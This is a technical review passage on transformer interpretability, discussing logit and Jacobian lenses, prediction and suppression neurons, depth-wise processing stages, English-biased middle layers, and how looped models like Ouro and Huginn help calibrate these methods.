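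For the third stage, the researchers took passages of 24 tokens and trained classifiers to predict, from neurons at the second-to-last token, whether the last token ended in "-ing". Classifiers that used groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and better than the model itself. But the classifiers were trained on one yes-or-no question, while the model has to predict over its whole vocabulary. Groups of ordinary neurons from the same layers might also have beaten the model, so testing them would be a useful control.

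To test the last stage, they ran each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model made the final output more confident, and repeating blocks at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth also improved benchmark scores. This test uses the model's real output rather than a lens, but repeating a layer can raise confidence without removing any noise. Suppose the first number of the stream favours the predicted word and the second has no effect on the logits. If the late layers turn (3, 3) into (4, 3), the first number is 0.80 after the final normalisation. Adding the same update again gives (5, 3) and raises the normalised first number to 0.86, even though the irrelevant 3 remains. Csordás and colleagues found that late updates in Llama 3.1 70B mostly point along the stream, which would make this effect likely.

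### Neurons that promote or suppress words

The neurons in the third and fourth stages are identified by reading weights as words. Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output vector. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation, a number that depends on the text, and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) treated the hidden state as a changing distribution over the vocabulary and each MLP output as an additive update to it. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding shows which words the neuron promotes. These updates add to the logits, so a neuron that adds 1 to a token's logit multiplies that token's probability by about 2.7 relative to tokens whose logits it doesn't change.

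Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a way to sort these neurons automatically. If $w$ is a neuron's output vector, $wW_U$ contains one number per vocabulary token. Its skew shows whether the extreme values lie mostly above or below the average, and its kurtosis shows how extreme they are compared with the rest. Both are easy to calculate for a vocabulary of 100 tokens:

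| Effect on the logits | Skew | Kurtosis | Type of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 2 tokens by 1 | 6.9 | 48 | Prediction |
| Lowers 2 tokens by 1 | −6.9 | 48 | Suppression |
| Raises 50 tokens by 1, lowers 50 by 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |
| Bell curve centred on zero | 0 | 3 | None of these |

Partition neurons stand out for their high variance instead. In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron raised the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowered the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and a partition neuron separated tokens that begin with a space from those that don't.

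Gurnee and colleagues counted these types in five versions of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random start. In all five, prediction neurons became common after about the halfway point, and suppression neurons became much more numerous at the very end. Results were largely the same in five Pythia models, so GPT-2's tied embeddings are not the cause. Lad and colleagues applied the procedure to their 16 models. Prediction neurons again appeared around the middle, and their density peaked at roughly 85 per cent of the depth.

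Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress, such as "1970" for a neuron that suppresses years, although their name implies that they remove bad candidates. They propose that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that together with prediction neurons it gives a better estimate of how likely a year is. This can make the prediction less confident rather than sharper, for example if the neuron lowers the probability of a year from 90 to 70 per cent.

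The sign of the skew also causes a problem in the five Llama and Qwen models that Lad and colleagues studied. In these models' MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which can take either sign. Flipping the sign of both the weights that produce this number and the neuron's output vector leaves the model's computation unchanged, but turns a prediction neuron into a suppression neuron. Training starts from random weights with no preferred sign, so both versions are equally likely. Each layer should therefore contain about as many prediction neurons as suppression neurons, which makes it hard to explain why Lad and colleagues find that suppression neurons come to outnumber prediction neurons in the late layers of all their models. Counting neurons with high kurtosis, whatever their skew, avoids this problem.

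Some neurons do little to directly favour one token over another. One in the last layer of GPT-2 medium had the 15th-largest weights of any neuron in the model but the least varied direct effect on the logits, so a count of prediction and suppression neurons would miss it. Gurnee and colleagues found that it works through the final normalisation. Its output lengthens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less confident, although the tokens mostly keep their order. The researchers also saw a few cases where a higher activation made the prediction more confident, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

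### Measurements that share the unembedding

Lad and colleagues observe that the logit lens's divergence from the final output falls fastest where prediction neurons become more common. The two measures look like separate evidence for the start of the third stage, but they are closely linked. If we leave out normalisation and constant terms, the logits that the lens reads after a given number of layers are

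$$h_l W_U = h_0 W_U + \sum_{k<l}\Big(\mathrm{attn}_k W_U + \sum_j a_{kj}\,w_{kj}W_U\Big)$$

Here $\mathrm{attn}_k$ is what attention adds in layer $k$, and $a_{kj}$ and $w_{kj}$ are the activation and output vector of neuron $j$ in that layer. The skew and kurtosis of the vectors $w_{kj}W_U$ define the neuron types.

Suppose the first half of a model keeps its vectors in rotated coordinates, and the middle layers rotate them back. A neuron in the first half could still promote years, but its product with the unembedding would look like a random direction, with a kurtosis near 3, and the lens would produce nonsense at the same layers. Prediction neurons would seem to emerge at the midpoint, and the divergence would fall there, even though the model had been building predictions all along.

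The neuron counts depend only on weights, while the divergence also depends on attention and on which neurons are active. Near the end of the network, prediction neurons become rarer while the divergence keeps falling. The two measures agree at the midpoint, but this doesn't rule out a change of coordinates. One could test for this by applying the tuned lens's translator, or the average Jacobian, to each neuron's output vector before the unembedding. If early neurons then promoted coherent groups of words much more often than random vectors did, a change of coordinates would explain at least part of the apparent boundary.

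Attention to nearby tokens, the size of attention outputs relative to MLP outputs, and classifier accuracy do not use the unembedding. Neither do the deletion results, which come from the model's actual output. Lad and colleagues also compared layers by centred kernel alignment, which checks whether texts with similar hidden states in one layer also have similar hidden states in another. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the score. They found blocks of similar layers, which is better evidence for stages than a smooth decline in similarity would be. However, a few dimensions with very large variance can dominate such a score. Two of these dimensions appear at layer 4 in Pythia 12B, and they could create the edge of a block there without any wider change in what the model computes.

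Gurnee and colleagues offer more evidence that doesn't depend on the unembedding. They recorded neuron activations over 100 million tokens and matched neurons that fire on the same text in differently trained copies of GPT-2 medium. A neuron's best match tended to be at a similar depth in the other copies. Neurons that respond to one particular word were mostly in the first two of the 24 layers, while neurons that respond to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. This fits the idea that early layers process local text. But neurons for grammatical features were spread throughout the network, and only about 1 per cent of the model's neurons had a close match in the other copies.

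### English in the middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, identified three phases using a different method. They studied Llama-2, whose training text was almost 90 per cent English, and asked whether it uses English internally when it handles other languages. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for the answer. The correct next token was "花" ("flower"). The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens in both Chinese and English translation, so they could read both probabilities directly from the logit lens.

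Neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the English word rose sharply, and it gave way to the Chinese one only near the end. In the 80-layer version, with 70 billion parameters, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 | None |
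| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

They also measured "token energy", which is how closely a hidden state lines up with the vocabulary's output vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another. It stayed around 20 per cent until layer 70, then rose to 30 per cent. Most of the hidden state in the middle phase therefore points in directions the logit lens can't read.

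Wendler and colleagues chose not to use the tuned lens because its translators learn to reproduce the model's final output, which is Chinese in this task. The translators would therefore turn a hidden state that stood for "flower" into "花" and erase the effect under study.

The logit lens scores only tokens, however, so a high-scoring English word doesn't show that the model is computing in English. Suppose the first number of a hidden state encodes the concept of a flower and the second encodes language. The output vector for "flower" is (1, −0.5) and the one for "花" is (0.8, 0.8). A middle-layer hidden state of (3, 0) contains the concept but no language, yet "flower" gets a logit of 3 and "花" only 2.4, because the vector for "flower" has the larger first number. If later layers add (0, 2) to select Chinese, the logits become 2 and 4.

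Wendler and colleagues prefer roughly this interpretation. They propose that Llama-2 works first in an "input space", then in a "concept space" biased towards English, and finally in an "output space" of particular words. They don't think it translates the text into English and then works from the translation.

The evidence for their first phase is weaker. They suggest that the early layers handle tokenization and combine words into larger units, but they read the lens only at the last position of the prompt, which is the opening quotation mark. There is no split word to join at that position. The information about "fleur" is at earlier positions, and attention has to move it to the last one before either translation can appear. The lens may therefore show no translation in the first half of the model because this move happens late. The near-maximal entropy may also come partly from the normalisation,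 which shrinks all the logits when most of the hidden state's length lies in directions the lens can't read.

The middle language isn't always English. *The Latin Substrate* describes work by Zhong and colleagues (2025) on Japanese models, whose middle layers switch between English and Japanese depending on the target language. It also reports that Saji and colleagues (2025) found romanised words in middle layers during translation involving languages with non-Latin scripts. A bias towards whichever language dominates the training text would explain the English and Japanese readings.

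*The Latin Substrate* also used a method other than the lens to test how models choose a script. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the same sentences in Hindi's usual Devanagari script and in Latin letters, then copied the outputs of individual attention heads from one run into the other. When they did this throughout generation, copying the outputs of just five heads, all in layers 20 to 30 of 32, made the model switch from Latin letters to Devanagari every time. No small group of heads stood out for the switch from Devanagari to Latin letters.

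This supports the idea that a late stage determines the written form of the output. It is weaker evidence on whether English or Latin letters are a necessary intermediate step, because steering the script doesn't show what form the earlier layers used. The researchers also trained classifiers to identify the script from a sentence's average hidden state, and report that accuracy rose with depth from near chance to near perfect. The low early accuracy is odd, because the two scripts use different characters and largely different tokens, so a classifier should be able to tell them apart even from the embeddings. The classifier may have handled the small vectors of the early layers poorly.

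### Other ways to divide the layers

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage account by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2026): mixing, compression and refinement. In the first stage, attention moves information between tokens. In the second, a few extremely large activations dominate the hidden states and make them much less varied. The hidden states also work best as general-purpose summaries of the text at this stage. In the third, the model refines its next-token prediction.

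Blayney and colleagues measure mixing by the entropy of attention. The score is 1 if a token spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it, and 0 if it attends to only one. A head that attends only to the previous token scores 0 on this measure but would count as perfectly local in Lad and colleagues' measurements. The two accounts therefore place different kinds of attention early in the model.

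*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) names its stages conceptualization, reasoning and textualization. For the question "What is the capital of France?", early layers would encode what the question asks, middle layers would find "Paris", and late layers would put the answer into words. In what the paper calls a toy experiment, the hidden states of different questions in the same language became less similar at first, stayed dissimilar through the middle layers, and grew similar again near the end. The late rise in similarity fits a stage of writing in a particular language, but it could also occur because both answers start with a common word, or because the late layers add the same large vector for every text.

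*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) also describes four stages, but they are steps in solving a mathematical word problem. The researchers mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B and found the same sequence in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. In the two smaller models, decoding success for number tokens jumped from chance to about 0.8 at the third stage. The final answer became decodable later, with success reaching 0.78 to 0.86 near the last layer. If the researchers used trained classifiers for decoding, this order doesn't depend on the logit lens. But a model must have the numbers before it can compute an answer from them, so the result could reflect the order of steps in this kind of problem rather than a division of labour that holds for all text.

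Other accounts divide depth into only two parts. Csordás and colleagues describe a first half that later tokens depend on and a second half that works mainly on the current output. In "Guess-then-Refine", early layers guess common words and later layers correct those guesses. The number of stages depends partly on how finely each group chose to divide gradual changes.

### Whether the boundaries coincide

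Boundaries from several models and methods can be compared as percentages of depth:

| Model | Earlier change | Later change | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 models (Lad and colleagues) | About 50% | About 85–90% | Logit lens and neuron types |
| Llama-2 70B (Wendler and colleagues) | 50% | 88% | Logit lens and token energy |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38% | 92% | Jacobian lens |
| Llama 3.1 70B | About 50% | None clear | Skipping layers |
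| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 69% | Skipping and repeating blocks |

The three late changes fall close together, between 85 and 92 per cent of depth, but they all come from methods that use the unembedding. At the last layer, both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens give the model's actual output, so their readings have to turn into the next word at some point before then. MLP outputs also grow near the end, which is evidence of a late change that doesn't rely on the unembedding, though it doesn't show what the larger outputs do.

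The change around the middle has better support, because Csordás and colleagues also found it in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping layers. In Qwen3-8B, however, intervention experiments found the boundaries at different depths. Differences between the models or the tasks could explain this, since the Qwen experiment measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A direct comparison would apply all these methods to the same model and text.

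Layer swaps also test for stages, because swapping neighbouring layers should do more damage at a boundary than within a stage. Lad and colleagues put the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling in the middle layers, but those layers were remarkably robust to swaps. This counts against a sharp boundary there, though it fits their caution that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages may overlap within one layer.

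They also warn that their results are averages and that individual tokens may take different paths. Suppose the lens's divergence in a 32-layer model drops suddenly from 8 bits to 0, at layer 8 for half the tokens and at layer 24 for the other half. The average would be 8 bits before layer 8, 4 bits from there until layer 24, and 0 afterward. It would seem to show three stages, although each token went through only two. In the tuned-lens results, determiners reached the top rank around layer 5 and nouns around layer 20, which suggests that differences this large could occur.

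However, averaging can't turn gradual changes in individual tokens into a sudden one, so a sharp change in the average shows that many tokens changed at about the same depth. Wendler and colleagues found such a change in the middle of Llama-2 with translation and fill-in-the-blank prompts, but these were simple tasks with one-word answers, and the researchers read only the last position. One could test whether ordinary text has the same boundary by locating the change for each token separately and plotting the distribution of layers.

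### Whether the four stages are universal

Lad and colleagues call their stages universal. Their 16 models come from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), but all are conventional language models that predict the next token, and the largest has only 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the main deletion and swap experiments on just the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, more cautiously presents the four stages as "a hypothesis".

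Later tests on larger models cover only parts of the proposal. *The Latin Substrate* reports similar results for script choice in Llama-3.1-70B and in Aya-Expanse, a multilingual model with up to 32 billion parameters. These results, together with the layer-skipping and word-problem experiments on 70-billion-parameter models, make it likely that large models also divide work by depth. None of these studies tests whether the models' layers follow Lad and colleagues' four stages in order.

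The evidence is clearer in looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. Blayney and colleagues looked for mixing, useful summaries and refinement in four of these models. The stages mostly repeated within each pass through the loop, so one pass resembled the full depth of an ordinary model. In a Llama model converted into a looped one, the layers before and after the loop kept the first and last stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones. A model can therefore repeatedly update its answer and still divide each pass into stages.

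But one of the four, Huginn-0125, did not show the mixing pattern of any known ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream, which prevents the very large activations that usually accompany the stages. Removing the MLP that produces such activations in another model also changed that model's stages. A third looped model, Parcae, had the same stages as an ordinary model of the same design and size, but these differed from the stages of older language models. In these cases the stages depended on details of the architecture, not just on the task of predicting text.

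The stages also depend on how a model encodes its input. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found blocks of similar layers in transformers that make predictions from tables, but they argue that the stages fall at different depths than in language models and can overlap. Most of these models were highly sensitive to losing the first layer. The first stage was less pronounced in models that extract good features from the table before the first layer, such as LimiX-2M and TabICL. Language models may likewise need detokenization because tokenizers split words into pieces. If so, a language model with a richer input encoder might need much less of it.

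## Testing the methods on models whose structure is known

Researchers can check a lens against transformers for which they know part of the answer beforehand, which they can't do for the middle layers of GPT-2. A looped transformer repeats the same layers, some training methods push middle states to be readable, and some tasks have intermediate values that anyone can work out by hand. The methods get some of these cases right, but the Jacobian lens has missed concepts that were present and has shown others about twelve steps late.

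### Thermometers, microscopes and detectors

Early thermometers raised the same problem. NYU lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature*, a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, compare thermometers filled with different liquids. They agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, but when mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water 26. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains, finding out which substance expands in the right way requires a trustworthy thermometer, which we can't choose without already knowing the right substance. A lens trained to match the final output has a known reference point only at the end of the model. To check its reading at layer 20, we would already have to know what layer 20 contains, which is what we wanted to use the lens to find out.

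Agreement between instruments is more useful evidence if they work differently. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes* (1983), recalls that microscopists were still debating in the 1860s whether the globules they saw were real or, as turned out to be the case, artefacts of the instrument. Hacking thought it reasonable to believe in small dark bodies inside blood platelets because electron and fluorescence microscopes both show them, and the two work on different physical principles. A trained lens and the logit lens end in the same normalisation and unembedding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a lens and an experiment that changes the hidden state. Hacking also stresses such interventions, noting that biologists become convinced that part of a cell is real partly by injecting fluid into it and watching what happens.

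Another difficulty is the experimenters' regress, described by the sociologist Harry Collins. Franklin (1999), in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, summarises it as the view that a correct result is one from a good apparatus, while a good apparatus is one that gives the correct result. If we prefer the lens that comes closest to the final output at every layer, we can't then present early convergence as a discovery. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Franklin's answer is that physicists can reasonably test an apparatus by calibrating it. We can calibrate a lens by testing it on models whose structure we already know.

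### Layers that really repeat

A looped transformer applies the same weights repeatedly, but it may do different work on each pass. For example, a layer could fetch information from other positions when the first number of the hidden state is 0, then set that number to 1 so that it makes a prediction on the next pass instead.

Blayney and colleagues tested whether the hidden states of looped models settle as the loop repeats. They ran four models for 128 passes and measured how far each layer's hidden states were from their values on the last pass. The states settled quickly in Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a looped one, but kept drifting in Ouro.

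When a model settles, each pass returns the hidden state to where it started, but the layers can still change it within the pass if their changes cancel. If one layer adds (0, 3) and the next adds (0, −3), a lens applied once per pass shows a constant prediction, while a lens applied after every layer shows two alternating predictions. Deleting either layer would spoil the result. The models that settled did follow cycles, with the hidden state settling at a separate point after each layer. The convergence claim can therefore hold across passes but fail across layers.

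The attention measurements correctly detected the repetition. A layer's attention pattern was more like its own pattern on other passes than like the patterns of other layers, so someone who didn't know the architecture could have worked out the length of the loop. Within each pass, Ouro mixed information between tokens much as ordinary Llama models do, although its developers trained it with loops from the start. The converted Llama kept the pattern of the model it came from.

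Huginn's attention resembles that of no known ordinary model, but its representation still developed usefully with depth. Trained classifiers could answer multiple-choice questions from its hidden states much more accurately after about ten passes than at the start, after which accuracy stopped improving. The usual measure of attention stages didn't show this development.

Looped models also allow a test that ordinary models don't, because researchers can run them for extra passes. A sequence that settles towards its last state will look convergent if that state is the target, even if it would have moved away again had it continued. Ouro normally stops after four passes. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which extra passes made Ouro perform worse, while Huginn's performance stayed constant or improved. Convergence towards Ouro's fourth pass therefore doesn't mean that the fourth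 pass is a natural stopping point.

To see what makes the difference, they trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number $\rho$ controls how much of the state passes directly to the next pass. Leaving out the nonlinear part, each pass computes

$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + e$$

where $e$ comes from the input. If $e$ is 1 and the state starts at 0, then $\rho = 0.25$ gives 1, 1.25, 1.31 and so on towards 1.33, whereas $\rho = 1$ gives 1, 2, 3, 4 without end. The trained models had seen at most 16 passes. Beyond that, the model with $\rho = 0.25$ kept the same attention stages and a steady perplexity. With $\rho = 1$ the hidden states kept growing, the stages drifted and perplexity rose.

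Cosine similarity would have hidden this growth. Blayney and colleagues also examined looped models with random weights. In pre-norm models that received the input only at the start, the hidden states grew without limit, yet the cosine similarity between successive states and a much later one suggested convergence. For example, if a state starts at (0, 1) and each pass adds (1, 0), it is (10, 1) after 10 passes and (128, 1) after 128. These two states are 118 units apart, but their cosine similarity is 0.996.

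### The Jacobian lens in looped models

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested the lens on two looped models, Ouro-2.6B and Huginn-0125, and, for comparison, on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model. Ouro-2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two ordinary layers, then a block of four layers that they ran 16 times, then two more ordinary layers.

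The standard lens, which uses the derivatives of Ouro's final state with respect to earlier ones, showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed concepts in the same hidden states. For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", they showed words such as "footwear" in the first loop and "Italy" in the second. With only the standard lens, we might have concluded that three quarters of the computation involved nothing the model could put into words.

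Distance explains part of the failure, since more of each effect cancels in the average when it passes through more layers. But the ordinary model has this problem too, and its lens could still carry "Italy" across 39 layers:

| From and to | Layers apart | Cosine similarity | Is "Italy" recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to the lens's target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
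| Ouro, second loop to third loop | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The similarity column measures how well the average derivative carries the hidden state as a whole. The Ouro map between loops scored better on this measure than the Qwen map, but it lost the concept. So overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a lens can find a particular concept.

Wang and Reid blame Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of each loop to be decodable as the next word. They argue that each loop turns its results into a form close to the output words, and that the next loop converts them back through a nonlinear step that an average derivative can't capture. The table uses only one riddle, but the results of their interventions are consistent with it. They replaced one concept with another and checked whether the answer changed to match. This worked in 38 per cent of trials when they maintained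 the swap through all three remaining loops, and in 21 per cent when they applied it only in the second loop. When the second-loop swap failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of loop two but fell to 44 by the end of loop four, while the original answer returned to first place.

The later loops were evidently working out the answer again, so a test that removes information from one loop is hard to interpret. When the researchers erased a single concept's direction throughout the middle layers of the second loop, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct, which might suggest that those layers weren't using the concept. When they erased the ten directions that best reconstructed each hidden state, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct. Erasing ten random word directions in the middle layers of loops two to four left 37 correct, so the number of directions alone doesn't explain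 the drop.

Huginn has no such training at the end of each pass, and its problem is mainly one of timing. For the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Wang and Reid looked for the answer with lenses aimed at four different depths:

| Lens aimed at | Passes where "Tokyo" ranks first |
|---|---|
| End of pass 4 | 2–3 |
| End of pass 8 | 7 |
| End of pass 12 | 10–11 |
| Final output | 14–15 |

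With only the standard lens, we would have thought the model found the answer on the fourteenth pass, but it had already found it by the third. Each lens worked only one or two passes back from its target.

Because of the same limit, the number of readable concepts falsely appeared to rise with depth when the researchers counted them with these four lenses. When they fitted a lens for every pass, the count stayed roughly level through the middle of the model and jumped only at the end. Reading an ordinary model through one lens has the same weakness, because each layer is closer to the target than the one before. This could explain part of the change from noise to concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but probably not all of it, since the experiment with mixtures of two countries didn't depend on the lens.

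A steady reading can also mislead. Huginn recomputed its answer on every pass, but because "Tokyo" remained readable throughout all 16 passes, the model seemed to have stored it. Huginn receives the encoded input again on each pass. When Wang and Reid cut off this input from the eighth pass, the median rank of the answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000. Replacing the input late in the run with the input from another prompt changed the model's output to the other prompt's answer.

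The derivatives contained clear evidence of Huginn's repeated weights. Wang and Reid compared the matrices of the lenses aimed at passes 8 and 12, matching each layer with the one at the same distance from its target. The average cosine similarity was 0.9991, and it fell to 0.43 when they shifted the comparison by one pass. In Ouro, however, lens matrices aimed at the final output showed no trace of the repetition. Matrices for the same layer in different loops had a similarity of 0.676, slightly less than the average of 0.711 for all pairs. Two layers with identical weights can therefore have different matrices in a standard Jacobian lens, so such a difference is weak evidence against the claim that two layers do similar work.

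### When training asks for convergence

Ouro is also an example of early-exit training, which prepares a model to give an answer before it has run to the end. In outline, its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{r=1}^{4} w_r\,\ell\big(h^{(r)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(r)}$ is the hidden state at the end of loop $r$, $w_r$ is the weight given to that loop, and $\ell$ is the loss from applying the output map directly to the state. At these four points the logit lens performs exactly the operation that training used, so we know it should work there.

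Wang and Reid found that the lens's KL divergence from the final output fell from about 2.5 bits after the first loop to 0.7 after the second and 0.1 after the third. After the third loop, the lens's top word matched the final one for 92 per cent of tokens. But 47 layers later, one layer before the end of the fourth loop, the divergence was about 1.2 bits and the match rate only 71 per cent. In the middle of the loops, the lens's top word matched the model's next token only 1 to 7 per cent of the time. Someone who applied the logit lens to every layer might think that the model repeatedly lost its answer, when it had only moved the information into a form the output map couldn't decode.

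Ouro's predictions do converge at the loop ends, but it was trained to make a good prediction at the end of each loop, so it would be circular to cite this as evidence that transformers naturally refine a guess. How the improvement is spread across the loops is more informative, because the loss doesn't require each loop to improve on the last. If one loop were enough for every problem, all four predictions could be the same. "Paris" was already the top answer to a simple question about the Eiffel Tower after one loop, but the riddle about Italy needed two, and the answer to 47 + 38 didn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth.

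Ouro also has a trained gate that determines after each loop whether to stop. Its average probabilities of stopping after loops one to four were 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. Wang and Reid treat this as independent confirmation that most of the refinement is done by the third loop. The gate doesn't use a lens, but it supports their conclusion less strongly than they suggest. It would still run the fourth loop for about half of all tokens, whereas the lens shows the top word changing in that loop for only 8 per cent. The gate may respond to changes in confidence that don't affect the top word.

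Huginn's developers scored only its final output, but they varied the number of passes during training. This resembles layer dropout applied to whole passes, since the model must produce an answer even without the later ones. At every depth of the repeated block, the logit lens's top word matched the model's next token at 15 to 25 per cent of positions. In layers 8 to 40 of Qwen, it matched at no more than 9 per cent. Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn's states are more readable because the output layer had to work after any number of passes. Training encourages this readability only indirectly, because two more layers stand between the repeated block and the output map.

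Ordinary layer dropout trains a model to tolerate deleted layers. It made so little difference to the image network of Veit and colleagues that a deletion test would hardly have shown which network was trained with it.

### One layer used six times

Rezaei Balef and colleagues directly compared repeated and separate layers in models for tables of data. They trained a small model with six layers, another with one layer, and a third that ran its single layer up to six times. On two collections of classification tasks, the one-layer model did clearly worse. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer model, with the same amount of computation but far fewer weights. They take this as support for the view that depth in these models mainly allows a computation to repeat.

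The experiment shows that six different layers aren't necessary for these tasks. It doesn't show whether the six-layer model also repeats one computation, because two models can produce the same answers by different methods. The small models have a design similar to that of TabPFN(v2), which was especially sensitive to layer swaps compared with the other five full-size models in the same paper. So a repeated layer can be sufficient even in a type of model whose separately trained layers are not interchangeable.

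Rezaei Balef and colleagues applied their decoders and layer deletions to the full-size models but not to the looped one. Testing the looped model the same way would help calibrate these methods. If the original decoder improved in sudden jumps there, as it did in an ordinary model, such jumps couldn't count as evidence that different layers hold different functions.

### Tasks with known intermediate values

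Some tasks let researchers score what a lens finds. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 7, 9 and 6, the intermediate value is 14, the remainder when 7 × 9 + 1 = 64 is divided by 50, and the answer is 35. The model was a three-layer transformer trained with CODI, a method that teaches a model to reason in a short series of vectors by imitating a version that writes out its steps. It produced six of these vectors before answering.

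In the two-step task, the logit lens found the correct intermediate value at all six positions. It gave that value an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. The lens succeeded across successive positions in a sequence, but Liang and Pan averaged its readings over layers, so the results don't test whether predictions converge from one layer to the next.

They then checked whether the model used the information they had found with the lens. In runs where they had changed the second input, they restored single hidden states from the correct run. Restoring the state at the marker just before the six vectors could recover every correct answer. Restoring it at the first vector recovered about 80 per cent, and at the second about 70 per cent in the earlier layers. Restoring it at the third vector or later recovered none, a difference between positions that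 the lens alone would not have revealed.

The model can use some of the later vectors, but correcting one vector at a time may not show this. If the answer position combines information from six copies of the same value, correcting one copy leaves five wrong ones. In another experiment, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from reading any of the six vectors or the markers on either side of them, and accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent. They then let it read one source at a time. Any one of the first four vectors restored most of the accuracy, including the third and fourth, which had seemed useless before. Neither the fifth nor the sixth did so, although the lens could read the correct value there too.

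In chains of four or more steps, both the logit lens and trained classifiers usually found only the last one or two intermediate values, even when the chain had 31 steps. But the model need not calculate every value that the task defines. Multiplying by 25 and dividing by 50, for example, leaves a remainder of 0 for every even number and 25 for every odd one, so the result shows only whether the earlier value was odd or even. Of the 49 possible inputs, only 20 share no factor with 50 and so preserve all the information. The chance that the last four inputs are all of this kind is about 3 per cent. A model can therefore do well by calculating mainly the last few steps, and failing to find steps that the model skipped would not be a fault in the lens.

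Liang and Pan checked this explanation by dividing by a prime number. No input then destroys information, so the model can't use the shortcut. When they used 41, accuracy dropped sharply and the lens no longer revealed even the last intermediate value. They found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how much information each step preserved. The lens's failure to reveal intermediate values on the harder tasks thus fits the model's behaviour, but it can't show what the model was doing instead.

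### From special models to ordinary ones

A calibration is reliable only to the extent that the known signal resembles the unknown one. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, and critics tested his type of detector with electrostatic pulses. On a Cardiff University page, Collins argues that Weber could have defended his results for longer by rejecting this calibration, since a detector might respond differently to a pulse than to a gravitational wave.

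Whether a result from a special model applies to an ordinary one depends on what caused it. The logit lens works at the end of Ouro's loops because the training loss applies the output map there. Ordinary language models have no such loss at their middle layers, so this success gives us no reason to trust the lens on them. The Jacobian lens loses concepts between Ouro's loops, and if Wang and Reid are right that the same training causes this, an ordinary model should not have the problem.

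The loss of information over long distances is a separate problem that comes from averaging over many texts and many layers. Wang and Reid measured this loss in Qwen as well. So a concept that a Jacobian lens finds only in the late layers of an ordinary model may have been present earlier. Aiming more lenses at middle layers would be one way to check.

Successes on small arithmetic models are weaker evidence about how the logit lens performs on general language models. Liang and Pan's transformer had three layers and learned one kind of task, with a teacher that wrote out the intermediate values during training. When they removed both the teacher's training and the requirement to imitate its hidden states, the readable late values disappeared. A general language model rarely has such a direct reason to represent each step as a single word. The experiment shows that the logit lens can read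 a true intermediate value, but not how often it would find one in GPT-2 or Llama.

Comparisons between existing models are also hard to interpret. Ouro and Huginn differ in size, training data, architecture and whether they receive the input again on every pass. Wang and Reid acknowledge that they studied only one pretrained model of each kind. Pairs of models that differ in only one respect would give better evidence. Blayney and colleagues made such comparisons, studying stages by comparing Parcae with a one-pass version and stability by varying $\rho$. To test lenses, one could train the same ordinary transformer with and without a loss at its middle layers, then compare the lens's readings at each layer with the effect of copying that layer's hidden states into another run. If the lens predicted those effects only in the model with the extra loss, its success on that model would be no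 reason to trust it on the model without the loss.
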